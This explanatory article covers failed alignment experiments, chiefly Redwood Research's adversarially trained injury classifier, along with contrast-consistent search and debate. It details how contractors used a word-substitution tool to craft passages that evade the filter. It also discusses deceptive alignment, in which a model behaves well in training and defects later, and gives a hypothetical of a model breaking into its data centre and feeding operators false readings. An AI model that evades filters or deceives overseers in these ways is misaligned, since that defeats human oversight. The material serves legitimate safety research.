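# Failed experiments and abandoned research directions in AI alignment, 2021–2024

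## Three research directions and how to judge a failed test

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers intend, including when the systems become too capable for people to check their work by hand. For a long time, much of the writing on alignment was theoretical. Around 2021, as large language models became more available, more researchers began to test alignment ideas experimentally, and some of the tests went badly.

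Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to train a near-perfect filter for injuries in stories. Collin Burns and colleagues developed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method of looking for what a language model represents as true without relying on the model's answers. Redwood also developed causal scrubbing, a test of whether a proposed explanation of a neural network is right. By 2024, work on all three had stopped or changed course.

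None of the three cases closely fits the pattern of an idea failing and its inventors giving it up. Redwood denied that its filter had shown a negative result. The main critique of CCS came from people who had not invented it. Causal scrubbing lowered its inventors' confidence in a much wider programme. A result can come before an abandonment without causing it, so deciding whether it was the cause takes some care about what a failed test can prove.

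### Models, loss, probes and ablation

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It writes a story or answers a question by repeatedly picking a likely token, adding it to the text, and predicting again.

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic in layers, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers to lower the loss, which measures how bad the predictions are. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 50%, and about 4.6 if it gave 1%. The rules the finished network follows come from training rather than from a programmer, and the people who ran the training generally cannot read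 them off the numbers.

A classifier sorts inputs into categories. Redwood's injury classifier took a passage of fiction with a proposed continuation and estimated the probability that the continuation introduced or worsened a physical injury. Turning that probability into a decision requires a threshold. A stricter threshold blocks more injuries but also more harmless text. A classifier's failure rate therefore means little without the threshold and how much harmless text it blocks.

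While a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cut-off. If a probe can separate true statements from false ones, the activations contain information that tracks truth, regardless of what the model writes. This doesn't show that the network uses that information. Researchers normally train probes on examples with known answers, which is difficult for questions nobody can answer.

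Ablation tests whether a part of the network matters by disabling it. Researchers replace an activation with zero or an average and measure how much the loss increases. In resampling ablation, they replace it with its value on another input. If resampling barely changes the loss, the difference between the two inputs did not matter at that point in the network.

### What each bet was for

Most machine learning aims at good average performance, which isn't enough when a single error could be irreversible. A system with an error rate of one in a thousand will make about a thousand errors in a million decisions. High-stakes reliability means avoiding even one catastrophic failure during deployment, and Redwood wanted to find out whether existing techniques could come close to it.

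Redwood used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. It wanted a model that would write stories about as well as before but never describe someone getting hurt. Its main tool was adversarial training, searching for inputs on which a model fails and training it on them, usually over several rounds. Success would have been early evidence that developers can nearly eliminate a specified bad behaviour even when people are trying hard to provoke it. But people could still find injuries that the classifier let through.

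CCS addressed a different danger, that a model's answers may not match what it represents internally. The Alignment Research Center, another non-profit, described this problem in December 2021 and called it "eliciting latent knowledge". Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the system may still represent internally that the diamond is gone, because it draws on much more than the camera image. But if its trainers reward answers that look right to people watching the screen, the answer "the diamond is safe" gets full reward. Training can then produce a model that answers as a human observer would. Such a model gives the same answers as one that reports what it knows on every question that people can check.

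A Google DeepMind researcher described this worry in practical terms in a talk, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. Developers train models for performance without fully understanding how the models achieve it. They can ask a model for its reasons, but they need a way to check the reply without relying on more of the model's output. Labelled examples would help, but the riskiest cases have none, because it is easier to measure how well a system performs than to learn why. Unsupervised methods are attractive because they need no labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and trains a probe whose probabilities for the two must add up to one. If it had worked as hoped, it would have given overseers something like a lie detector for questions they could not answer themselves.

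Causal scrubbing is a method from mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the computations its parts carry out. A researcher might claim that one component finds the earlier occurrence of a name and another copies it forward. Such a claim can fit every example in the write-up and still be wrong, or explain only a small part of the behaviour. Causal scrubbing tests it by replacing every activation that could be replaced without affecting the behaviour if the explanation were right, then measuring how much of the network's performance remains. If this score had been trustworthy, researchers could have used it to compare explanations and reject the bad ones. Eventually, a developer who claimed to know why a model behaves safely would have had to show that the explanation passed the test.

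Redwood began the injury project in August 2021 and published its results in May 2022. CCS and causal scrubbing both appeared in December 2022. In December 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published their critique of CCS, and Redwood researchers published a paper on AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely out of untrusted models. Control remained Redwood's main subject through 2024.

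### Four questions about a failure

A negative result, in the strict sense, is one where a method fails a sound test, so the failure is evidence against the method. A result is inconclusive when poor execution or a badly chosen task could explain the failure just as well. Outsiders often cannot tell the two apart, and sometimes the researchers cannot either. Four questions help to distinguish them.

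- **How likely was this failure if the direction was sound?** First attempts at hard engineering problems mostly fail, including attempts at things that later work. A failure that nearly every good idea would also have suffered is weak evidence.
- **Could execution explain it?** Noisy labels, a small model, an inexperienced team or a task with fuzzy edges can all sink an experiment. This overlaps with the question before it, and deliberately so, because the details of execution are where one looks for an estimate of how often a sound idea would have failed.
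- **What would continuing have cost?** A week of one person's time and a year of a ten-person team call for very different levels of hope.
- **What better alternatives existed?** Researchers may leave a direction whose prospects have not changed at all, because something more promising has turned up. In that case the failed test did not cause the departure, even if it came a month earlier.

It also matters whether a team abandons a project, a method, or a research direction. A project is one team's effort on a particular task with a particular budget. A method is a technique that many projects could use. A research direction is a line of work with a shared goal and approach, and it can outlive any project or method within it.

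| Case | Project | Method | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury filter | Redwood's injury classifier | Adversarial training | High-stakes reliability |
| CCS | The experiments of 2022 | Contrast-consistent search | Finding latent knowledge in activations |
| Causal scrubbing | Redwood's checks of particular explanations | Causal scrubbing | Mechanistic interpretability |

Ending a project needs little justification, since projects end anyway. To drop a method, a researcher should have grounds to think that better execution would fail too. To drop a direction as hopeless, they should have a reason that applies to every method in it, including the untried ones. In conversation, people easily slide from ending a project to rejecting its method, and then to dismissing the whole direction.

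Much of this reasoning has a precedent in Steinhardt's (2018) *Research as a stochastic decision process*, which recommends doing whatever is most informative per unit of time. Steinhardt assumes that failures occur at a constant rate during a step, so a step that takes time T and succeeds with probability p has a failure rate of ln(1/p)/T. Researchers should take the steps with the highest rates first. In one of his examples, a 12-hour task with a 90% chance of success has a rate of about 0.009 per hour, while a two-hour task with a 65% chance has a rate of about 0.215, so the two-hour task should go first. A team that orders its work this way finds out that an idea is doomed sooner than a team that starts with the comfortable parts.

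Steinhardt argues that one failed attempt is not enough to rule out a broad idea, since it may have covered, in his illustration, perhaps 0.1% of the ways to carry the idea out. Nor does he think waning enthusiasm rules an idea out. When he feels pessimistic about an approach, he looks for an argument that it cannot work, and if he finds none, he often ends up more hopeful than before. He also looks for the cause of a failure, because it shows whether similar methods will fail as well. He reports having once spent months on different approaches to a problem before noticing that they all failed for the same reason.

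This would be too demanding as a rule for when to stop, because nobody can rule out the other 99.9% of implementations. A team can instead decide to stop based on the questions about cost and alternatives, and say so without claiming to have shown that the idea fails.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher gives a direction a 40% chance of being able to work. If it cannot work, a test of it will fail 95% of the time and pass the other 5%, either by fluke or because the test was too easy. These numbers are invented to show the pattern.

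If we think a direction has a 40% chance of working, a failed test should lower that estimate by an amount that depends on the quality of the test. Assume the test would fail 95% of the time if the direction cannot work. A clumsy test might also fail 70% of the time when the direction can work. The probability that the direction can work and the test fails is then 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28, and the probability that it cannot work and the test fails is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given evidence, puts the new estimate at 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.57), or about 33%. If the test was well run and would fail only 20% of the time when the direction can work, the new estimate is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.57), or about 12%.

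| Test | Chance of failure if the direction can work | Belief after a failure | Belief after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 70% | 33% | 80% |
| Well run | 20% | 12% | 91% |

So two researchers can start from the same belief and see the same outcome, yet one should barely change plans while the other should seriously consider abandoning their research direction.

Failure in the clumsy test lowers the belief by seven points, but success would have raised it by forty. A crude early experiment can therefore be well worth running for the chance of success, even though its failure is weak evidence.

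Five poorly run tests that all fail would lower the belief from 40% to about 13%, roughly as far as one well-run test that fails, but only if the failures are independent. Five attempts by one team with the same data set and the same unnoticed bug should count as closer to one attempt than to five.

The 95% is also questionable. If a test is so easy that half of all unworkable directions would pass it, success in even a well-run test raises the belief that a direction is workable only from 40% to about 52%. This matters for CCS, whose first results looked good, because a probe can meet a consistency requirement by finding something other than knowledge.

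Whether a team should continue depends on more than these percentages. It might reasonably carry on at 12% if success would be very valuable, the next test needs few resources and it has no better idea. It might also reasonably drop a direction it rates at 40%, before running any test, for one it rates at 60%.

### A contrast: debate after 2022

In debate, another alignment proposal, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The first tests on long reading passages used arguments written by people. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges 90 seconds with a story and one argument for each of two answers. The arguments did not improve accuracy. To see whether rebuttals would help, the same group added them in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer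 Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Under the simpler of two incentive schemes, judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with both rounds, which was not a significant difference.

Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote both studies, kept working on debate and changed the test with new collaborators. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid the story from the judges except for quotations, let judges ask questions and prolong the debate, and recruited experienced debaters. Judges reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% when a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debates between models raised accuracy above the unaided level,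 from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for model judges. Judges who cannot see the story have more to gain from anyone who quotes it, so these results show where debate helps but do not overturn the 2022 findings.

Work in 2025 included theory on arguments too tangled for a judge to follow and a sketch of a safety case built on debate. Experiments in 2026 had mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found gains in three of five model pairings, the ones where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found that a model trained through debate exploited its judge's errors less than a model trained without a critic. They had to cap the length of critiques because in early runs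 the critic won almost every time by writing more. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate raised human judges' scores from 41.3% to 57.6%, while most of the weaker model judges had no comparable gain and some got worse.

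## How Redwood's injury classifier was built and attacked, and how often it failed

Redwood's story-writing system used two language models. One generated the next sentence of a story, and the other classified that sentence as safe or unsafe to show. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built the system, how people attacked it and how often it failed.

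### One model writes, the other checks

The system takes a prompt of three sentences from a story and writes one more, the continuation. The stories are fan fiction from a 300-gigabyte archive of fanfiction.net. The generator is GPT-Neo-2.7B, an openly available language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which Redwood fine-tuned on the archive. The team worked through the files in alphabetical order and stopped early, so stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider were heavily overrepresented. When prompted for the narrator's name, an early version of the generator gave "Alex" about 70% of the time.

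The classifier is a fine-tuned copy of DeBERTa-v3-large, which has 304 million parameters, about a ninth as many as the generator. It reads the prompt and the continuation together and gives a score between 0 and 1, nominally the probability of an injury. If the score is above the threshold, the system discards the continuation and draws another from the generator, a procedure called rejection sampling. It repeats this until a continuation passes, and outputs nothing if the first 100 all fail.

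Redwood had planned a second stage that would use the classifier's scores to train a generator that needed no filter. It dropped this stage during the project because it thought the new generator would mostly save computing time. Safety then depended on the classifier alone, and every injurious continuation it let through counted as a catastrophe.

The team had also planned at first to exclude failures where the generator's later text gave no sign that it had recognized the injury either, because they wanted to study deliberate harm rather than misreading. The published failure counts have no such exemption and include any injury that human readers saw but the classifier let through.

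### What counted as an injury

Labellers judged whether each continuation of a prompt, on the most natural reading, introduced an injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an injury in the prompt was worse than the prompt had suggested. The injury had to have begun by the end of the continuation and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted. Damage to robots and skeletons did not, which led labellers to ask whether harm to vampires and the Terminator counted.

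A continuation can break the rule against introducing injuries without describing any violence. For example, it introduces an injury if a character mentions a brother who died years ago and the prompt gave no hint of his death. The classifier therefore had to detect implied injuries as well as explicit ones, even though Redwood had chosen the task for its simplicity.

More than 100 people labelled passages, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Most were contractors Redwood found through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Surge. They had to match Redwood's answers on ten passages to show that they understood the rule. They could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and Redwood treated "Unsure" as an injury in training, to push the classifier towards caution. Of the training passages, 89% had one label and the rest had at least two.

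Two people labelled every passage in the test data, and a more trusted third person settled disagreements. The two disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary passages and 10.2% of the adversarial ones, so the adversarial passages were evidently much closer to the edge of the definition of injury. Because of a misunderstanding with a vendor, the test labellers had no "Unsure" option for borderline passages, and many borderline attacks were labelled as injuries.

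| Data | Passages | Share injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Initial stories, training | 166,210 | 10% |
| Initial stories, validation | 102,297 | 5% |
| Ordinary stories, test | 100,033 | 2.4% |
| Handwritten attacks, training | 1,492 | 46% |
| Automatic paraphrases, training | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted rewrites, training | 4,904 | 62% |
| Tool-assisted rewrites, test | 1,584 | 84% |

Researchers keep validation data out of training and use it to choose between versions of a model. The 2.4% in the test row is the natural rate of injuries, meaning the rate in the generator's unfiltered continuations of random prompts. A classifier learns slowly from so few positive cases, so Redwood searched the archive for scenes likely to contain injuries. One search was for "sliced" near a word for a weapon and away from words like "bread". The team also repeated the injurious passages up to five times in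 training.

### Three sources of adversarial examples

Redwood used the term "adversarial example" for any passage that people judge injurious and the classifier scores as safe. In most research on image classifiers, the term means a picture with changes too small for a person to notice. Redwood's attackers could write the continuation as well as the prompt, including sentences that the generator would almost never produce.

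This made the attackers' job easier, but Redwood allowed it for two reasons. Restricting people to the generator's own sentences would have sharply cut the supply of examples. The team also wanted a classifier that holds up on strange text, because it had in mind future systems that behave well except in rare circumstances nobody can list beforehand. The drawback is that a sentence that fools the classifier may never appear in the full system, because the generator would have to write it first.

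Redwood collected examples in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages by hand on a web page that showed the classifier's score, and they could submit a passage once its score fell below 5%. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the team kept five to ten paraphrases of each original that the classifier still let through.

For the third round, Redwood gave the contractors an editing tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested plausible replacements, ordered by how much each would lower the score. Ziegler and colleagues document one session in which a passage about a search through a hundred dead bodies started with a score of 67%. After 23 minutes of substitutions and manual edits, the passage still included the bodies but scored 0.2%.

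After each round, the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. This produced four classifiers: a baseline with no adversarial examples, one with the handwritten attacks, one with the paraphrases as well, and a final one with all three kinds. Every training set had 166,210 passages, because the team removed a random ordinary passage for each adversarial one it added. Any difference between the classifiers should come from the kind of data, not the amount. Redwood trained 25 versions of each classifier with different random seeds and learning rates and kept the best.

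The team also tried to automate the attack by training a language model to write passages on which two slightly different classifiers disagreed. The passages had little variety, and many were harmless ones that one classifier had wrongly flagged. More fundamentally, if a language model can reliably recognize injurious passages when the classifier cannot, Redwood could turn that model into a better classifier, and would then have to start the attack again.

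### How often injuries got through

To set the threshold, Redwood asked contractors to compare the quality of pairs of continuations, with a tie counting as half a win for each side. It then chose the strictest threshold at which the filtered text's win rate was still at least 48%, using the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. A filter that didn't affect quality would score 50%.

The resulting thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%, far stricter than the 5% threshold the attackers worked against while collecting training examples. In a direct check on 5,000 prompts, readers preferred the filtered text 49.2% to 49.6% of the time, depending on the classifier.

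| Classifier | Injuries passed, of 2,447 | Estimated injury rate after filtering | 95% interval | Harmless passages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 0.0030% | 0 to 0.0070% | 25.5% |
| With handwritten attacks | 3 | 0.0049% | 0 to 0.0100% | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases | 2 | 0.0034% | 0 to 0.0080% | 27.8% |
| With tool-assisted rewrites | 2 | 0.0022% | 0 to 0.0056% | 24.5% |

The baseline classifier, trained without adversarial examples, cut injuries from about 2.4% of continuations to 0.003%, a factor of around 800. Three rounds of adversarial training brought the estimate to 0.002%, but that difference is well within the margin of error, since each classifier let through exactly two injuries.

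The percentages, unlike the raw counts, are corrected for a difference between the test set and the working system. The test set has one continuation per prompt, while the working system keeps drawing continuations until the classifier accepts one. A prompt in the middle of a sword fight will usually end up with an accepted continuation in the working system, even if the classifier rejects nine out of ten. If the classifier also makes most of its mistakes on such prompts, a simple count of accepted test passages will understate the failure rate. Ziegler and colleagues therefore drew 100 more continuations for each accepted passage's prompt, measured the share *p* that the classifier accepted, and gave the passage a weight of 1/*p*. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of accepted passages that contain injuries divided by the total weight of all accepted passages. The correction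 raises the baseline's failure rate only slightly, from 0.0028% (two misses among roughly 72,700 accepted passages) to 0.0030%.

The weights ran from 1 to 100, so the estimate depends heavily on which injuries are in the sample. A single miss with a weight of 100 would have raised the estimate to about 0.1%, roughly thirty times higher. The researchers warn that their intervals are probably too narrow, because a few heavily weighted failures could easily be missing from a test set with only two or three failures.

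Only four different injuries in the test set got past any of the classifiers. The final classifier missed two of them. In one, a character tells another that he "didn't look so good" when they last met, which could mean that he was hurt, ill or drunk. The other refers to a past life, which implies that somebody died. The one clear case, a remark about a character who had died, got past the first three classifiers but not the final one. The final classifier may be a real improvement, but one example is too few to tell.

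Figures for how much text the filter rejects also vary, depending on what is counted. The classifiers rejected about 25% of randomly chosen passages, but 50–60% of the continuations that the generator proposed while the system was running. The second figure is higher because difficult prompts need many attempts. Suppose that 80 out of 100 prompts get an acceptable continuation 90% of the time and the other 20 only 15% of the time (invented numbers). Drawing once for each prompt produces 25 rejections, or 25%. If the system redraws until every prompt has an acceptable continuation, the easy prompts need about 89 draws and the hard ones about 133. The system rejects 122 of those 222 draws, or 55%.

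### Why the threshold did so much more than the training

Most injuries in ordinary fan fiction are easy to recognise, such as a character bleeding in a sword fight, and a decent classifier gives them high scores. Doubtful cases score lower. A threshold of 0.2% catches nearly all of those too, but it also rejects a great deal of harmless text.

Discarding good continuations did little harm in this task, because a story can continue in many ways and the system could sample another sentence just as good. Redwood also averaged quality over all prompts, most of which were unlikely to lead to an injury. When a prompt nearly required one, the filter could spoil the continuation or leave none, but such prompts were too rare to change the average much. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability they achieved to being able to set strict thresholds with little loss of quality, and they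 leave open whether this would be possible in other kinds of open-ended writing. A system that has to give the one correct answer to a question would lose more by discarding a quarter of its good answers.

Adversarial training is meant to change the scores that passages get, whereas moving the threshold only changes which scores are accepted. The classifier has blind spots where it scores injuries as low as harmless text. Random stories rarely land in these blind spots, so closing some of them barely changes the ordinary failure rate. An attacker looks only for blind spots, and can keep editing a passage until its score is below any threshold the developers set.

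From each adversarial example, the classifier learns mainly about similar passages. The final training set had 18,910 of these examples, two-thirds of which were paraphrases of a much smaller handwritten set. The team tested every classifier on the attacks that people had made against the others. The final classifier withstood most of the attacks that had beaten earlier ones, while passages that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. So the remaining failures were mostly ones that the earlier classifiers shared, and the training had introduced few new ones. Fixing only some of many possible failures makes the rest slower to find, which fits the modest gain that Redwood measured.

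With only two or three failures at the strict threshold, there was almost nothing left to improve, which could have hidden a benefit of adversarial training on ordinary text. Looser thresholds let many more injuries through, so a real difference ought to have been visible there. Redwood compared the four classifiers at 20 thresholds from 0.01% to 10% and saw no meaningful difference on ordinary text, even at the looser ones. The adversarial training didn't hurt on ordinary text either, although it had displaced more than a tenth of the ordinary training data.

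### How long a successful attack took

Failures on ordinary text were too rare to count, so the main evidence about adversarial training is how long people took to find a failure on purpose. Redwood collected attacks for 14 days. Contractors attacked different classifiers on different days without knowing which one they had, and the tool rescaled the scores so that the strict threshold looked like the familiar 5%. Other contractors then checked that each submitted passage contained an injury. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tool.

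| Classifier under attack | Minutes per success, with the tool | Minutes per success, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13 (95% interval 12–14) | 20 (16–24) |
| After all adversarial training | 26 (24–29) | 44 (31–67) |

Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to beat the classifier with the tool, and multiplied it by 2.2 without the tool (interval 1.5 to 3.5). Unlike the change in the ordinary failure rate, this increase is clearly more than noise. Redwood's original goal was that nobody would be able to find a prompt on which the filtered system had a noticeable chance of producing an injury. The final version was still far from that, since a contractor with the tool could beat it twice in an hour.

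The successful attacks also became somewhat milder. One researcher rated ten for each classifier, without knowing which classifier each had beaten, on a scale from 1 (no injury) to 10 (a specific injury of the greatest severity). The average fell from 6 for the baseline to 4.6 for the final classifier, each plus or minus about 1.1. The worst passage that beat the baseline reveals that a man has only one hand. In the worst passage that beat the final classifier, a woman arrives in the afterlife and sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he has died too. These results are suggestive at best, because one person rated only ten passages per classifier.

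It may also reflect the contractors more than the classifier, because severe failures remained and the contractors mostly did not find them. A member of the research team who attacked the final classifier with the same tool took about an hour to find a passage that was clearly not borderline. In it, a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly, and the sentence then moves on to advice about camouflaged ships and espionage.

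### What a failure cost to find

When Redwood announced the results in May 2022, it showed how strong its attack tool was by comparing the cost of finding a failure with and without it. At a failure rate of 0.003%, a tester who samples ordinary continuations at random has to label about 30,000 of them to find one failure, which Redwood estimated would cost around $10,000. A contractor with the tool found one every 13 minutes, for about $8, which Redwood described as roughly a thousand times cheaper.

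Readers objected that the comparison was unfair because the whole advantage of searching on purpose was credited to the tool. Random sampling is about the slowest way to find a failure, and a person trying to write one without any tool would also do far better than one in 30,000. Redwood agreed and ran the comparison without the tool, which produced the 20- and 44-minute figures.

At the same hourly pay, 20 minutes of unaided work costs about $12. Having a person deliberately look for failures therefore reduced the cost from $10,000 to $12, a factor of about 800. The tool reduced it further to $8, a factor of 1.5.

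The prices also explain why Redwood could not find out whether adversarial training had helped on ordinary text. If it had halved the true failure rate, the expected number of failures in a test set of 100,000 passages would have fallen from two to one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. To tell the two rates apart with some confidence, the team would have needed perhaps 40 failures against 20, which would have required about two million labelled passages. At Redwood's implied price of 33 cents a label, those would have cost more than $600,000. Systems that fail less often would cost even more to measure this way.

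Another reader asked whether the method had worked at all. He had hoped for a gain of many orders of magnitude, enough that no unassisted person could find a failure. He saw only a single doubling, and the first doubling is probably the easiest to achieve. One of the researchers replied that he had also hoped for more, though he thought the classifier was quite robust by the standards of machine learning. He guessed that an unassisted person would need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure, but nobody had yet tried this on the final classifier.

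### The follow-up experiments of September 2022

In September 2022 Redwood admitted that its first announcement had been too positive. It also published further results on how much the final classifier had learned from its adversarial examples, how severe its remaining failures were, and how much the tool helped.

The team set the strict threshold aside and used 50%, the ordinary dividing line for a classifier. At that setting the classifier called more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation data harmless. Well over half of those passages were injurious, and the classifier had trained on thousands like them. Redwood's explanation was that the model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. (It gave the share of injuries among the training rewrites as 79%, where the published paper has 62%. The higher figure may include the passages that labellers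 marked "Unsure".)

This result is compatible with the low failure rates that Ziegler and colleagues report for the same kind of validation data, because those rates apply at the strict threshold. A typical injurious rewrite must have scored between 0.2% and 50%, high enough for the filter to reject it but too low to say that the classifier had recognised an injury. Training had slightly raised the classifier's scores for such passages, but without the strict threshold that increase would have stopped almost none of them.

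A researcher also searched for another severe failure and found one after about 40 minutes with the tool. In it, a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and an irrelevant string of words again follows, this time about patrol boats and night-time spying. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, below its threshold of 0.18%. The researcher had edited the continuation as well as the prompt, and the generator would be unlikely to write such an odd sentence, so the whole story-writer would be unlikely to fail this way. But the classifier was clearly wrong, since the sentence states outright that the man dies.

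After the announcement in May, one of the researchers guessed that the tool's suggested word replacements made attacks something like ten times faster. Based on the head-to-head timings, Redwood later put the speedup at about two times, and the published averages are slightly lower, at 1.5 for the baseline classifier and 1.7 for the final one. The team still expected a much larger speedup for severe injuries like the exploding eyes, which took several passes of word-by-word replacement and would have been very laborious to produce by hand. It had no measurements for those because nearly all the attacks it timed were mild.

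## How Redwood interpreted the classifier results and ended the work

Redwood publicly discussed its classifier experiments in May, August and September 2022, and sounded less pleased each time. The measurements hardly changed over those months, but Redwood went from mostly comparing the final classifier with the baseline in May to comparing the classifier with the system it had set out to build by September.

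### From announcement to regret

In May, Redwood presented the work as progress against deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training but has a different goal and acts on it later. It reported that adversarial training had made the classifier harder to attack without making it worse on ordinary text. Both statements were true, but only the results showed that the time per successful attack had risen from 13 minutes to 26.

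Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, asked whether the method had worked at all, since a successful attack took only twice as long as before. He had always expected a filter to remove most injuries from random samples, and was a little surprised that this one had cut them only about a thousandfold. Daniel Ziegler, the project's leader, who posts as dmz, replied that the team had made more progress on attack than on defence. He added that 4,900 tool-assisted rewrites were not many for a model with 304 million parameters. He wasn't greatly worried that the attackers were winning, because he expected much larger models to learn more from each example.

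Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" when Filan (2022) interviewed him in August for *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. The team had hoped for many nines of reliability (99.9% is three nines), but adversarial training had not measurably added any on ordinary text. The filtered system reached between four and five nines. When the project began, an outside researcher who supported it had written that Redwood was aiming for something more like 10 to 30 nines than four. Ten nines would mean one failure in ten billion continuations.

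Ziegler also explained to Filan why the team had measured reliability in two ways. A deceptive model could wait to misbehave until it saw a clear sign that it was no longer in training, and deliberate attacks imitate that kind of change in circumstances. Alternatively, it could misbehave at random, rarely enough that it would probably not do so during training but often enough that it would at some point in a much longer deployment. Guarding against that requires a very low failure rate on ordinary text. Adversarial training had helped somewhat with the first danger but had no measurable effect on the second.

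Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), published a full reassessment on 17 September in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, saying that the team had fallen well short of its aim. He thought success would have been the first demonstration of a deep learning system avoiding a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability. The team would probably have had to invent new techniques, and could then have removed them one at a time to see which mattered. Instead, random sampling still turned up injuries, and severe failures remained. The team regretted the tone of its May announcement and added a note at the top.

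Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the paper, explained where that tone came from in a 2025 conversation with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt on Redwood Research's podcast. Redwood was competing with the newly founded Anthropic for staff and wanted to become the place where AI safety researchers went to work. Shlegeris felt at the time that Anthropic was presenting itself dishonestly and that he had to compete on those terms, which he now calls foolish. He wishes Redwood had relied on a reputation for accuracy instead. He was not much involved in the announcement, and he credits outside critics, above all Holden Karnofsky, with getting it corrected.

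The final version of the paper by Ziegler and colleagues reports that adversarial training doubled the time people needed to beat the classifier without the tool, but a conference abstract with the stronger claim that it tripled the time is still in circulation.

### Why Redwood called the result inconclusive

In the September post, Ziegler wrote, "We also don't think we've successfully demonstrated a negative result". He reasoned that poor choices in the training process could explain the failure. He took the project as evidence that nobody should expect to get robustness in a difficult setting while making lots of mistakes, but as little evidence about what a better-run project could achieve in an easier setting. He still called adversarial training one of the most promising ways to avoid rare catastrophic failures.

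A team that wants to keep going has a strong incentive to make this denial, and almost any failed experiment has flaws to blame. The denial is therefore informative only if the flaws are specific enough to check. Ziegler named four and labelled his account of them informed speculation.

The first was that the adversarial examples were too mild. Redwood had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as they could while keeping the passage injurious, and the easiest way to do that is to write an injury that barely counts. In one typical passage, a woman who has struggled to cut someone's throat tells her companion that he made it look easy yesterday. Ziegler thought it unsurprising that a classifier trained on such hints still missed a passage in which a man's eyes explode. But the classifier had also seen thousands of explicit injuries in its ordinary training data. It lacked examples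 of severe injury surrounded by strange or distracting text.

Ziegler also thought that the team had retrained too rarely. It updated the target model only once while contractors were using the final attack tool, so a contractor who found a trick could keep using it. He suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of these attacks and flag it more readily, without getting better at detecting injuries in general. With more rounds of retraining, recognisable attacks would have stopped working, and the contractors would have had to write passages that looked like ordinary fiction.

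The timings are weak evidence against this suspicion. Attacks without the tool also came to take about twice as long, so the classifier can't have learned only to spot the tool's word substitutions. But contractors wrote those attacks too, and the training data included handwritten examples, so the classifier could still have learned to recognize the contractors' shared habits. Attackers with unfamiliar methods would have been a better test. The closest thing to that test came from the researchers, who used the same tool with their own tactics and found severe failures in the final classifier within about an hour. Without comparable attacks on the baseline classifier, there is no way to tell whether training had slowed them down.

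The third explanation, that the model was too small, has the most evidence behind it. Ziegler concluded from the classifier's low scores on the validation rewrites that it had failed to fit its adversarial examples. Those scores don't establish that the model's size was the cause, though, because the classifier may have learned its training examples and failed to generalise to the validation data. In that case, more varied examples might have helped as much as a bigger model.

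A reader, Quintin Pope, tried the passage about the exploding eyes on GPT-3, a far larger model. GPT-3 missed the injury when he asked directly whether the text contained one, but found it when he had the model go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, replied that a different model would naturally classify the passage correctly, since the attack had targeted Redwood's classifier. He thought the important question was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking GPT-3 itself. Pope pointed out that GPT-3 had failed when asked directly, and suggested testing how hard it would be to fool a classifier that reasons before answering. In the paper, Ziegler and colleagues expected that larger models would do much better but that the situation would stay qualitatively the same, because the best models of the time still misunderstood many things that people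 understand.

The last explanation was that the task differed from the catastrophes that worried Redwood. The classifier could fail simply by not understanding a sentence, whereas a catastrophe such as a model breaking into the data centre that runs it and feeding its operators false readings takes skill. Ziegler thought that a model capable of this should find it easy to refrain if it had the right incentives. He proposed counting only injuries that the continuation vividly describes, and training the generator itself instead of a filter. A weak model would then almost never fail, because it would rarely write such a scene by accident. He also told Filan that the team should have used a narrow definition of catastrophe for testing and a wider one for training, to leave a safety margin, instead of the same broad definition for both.

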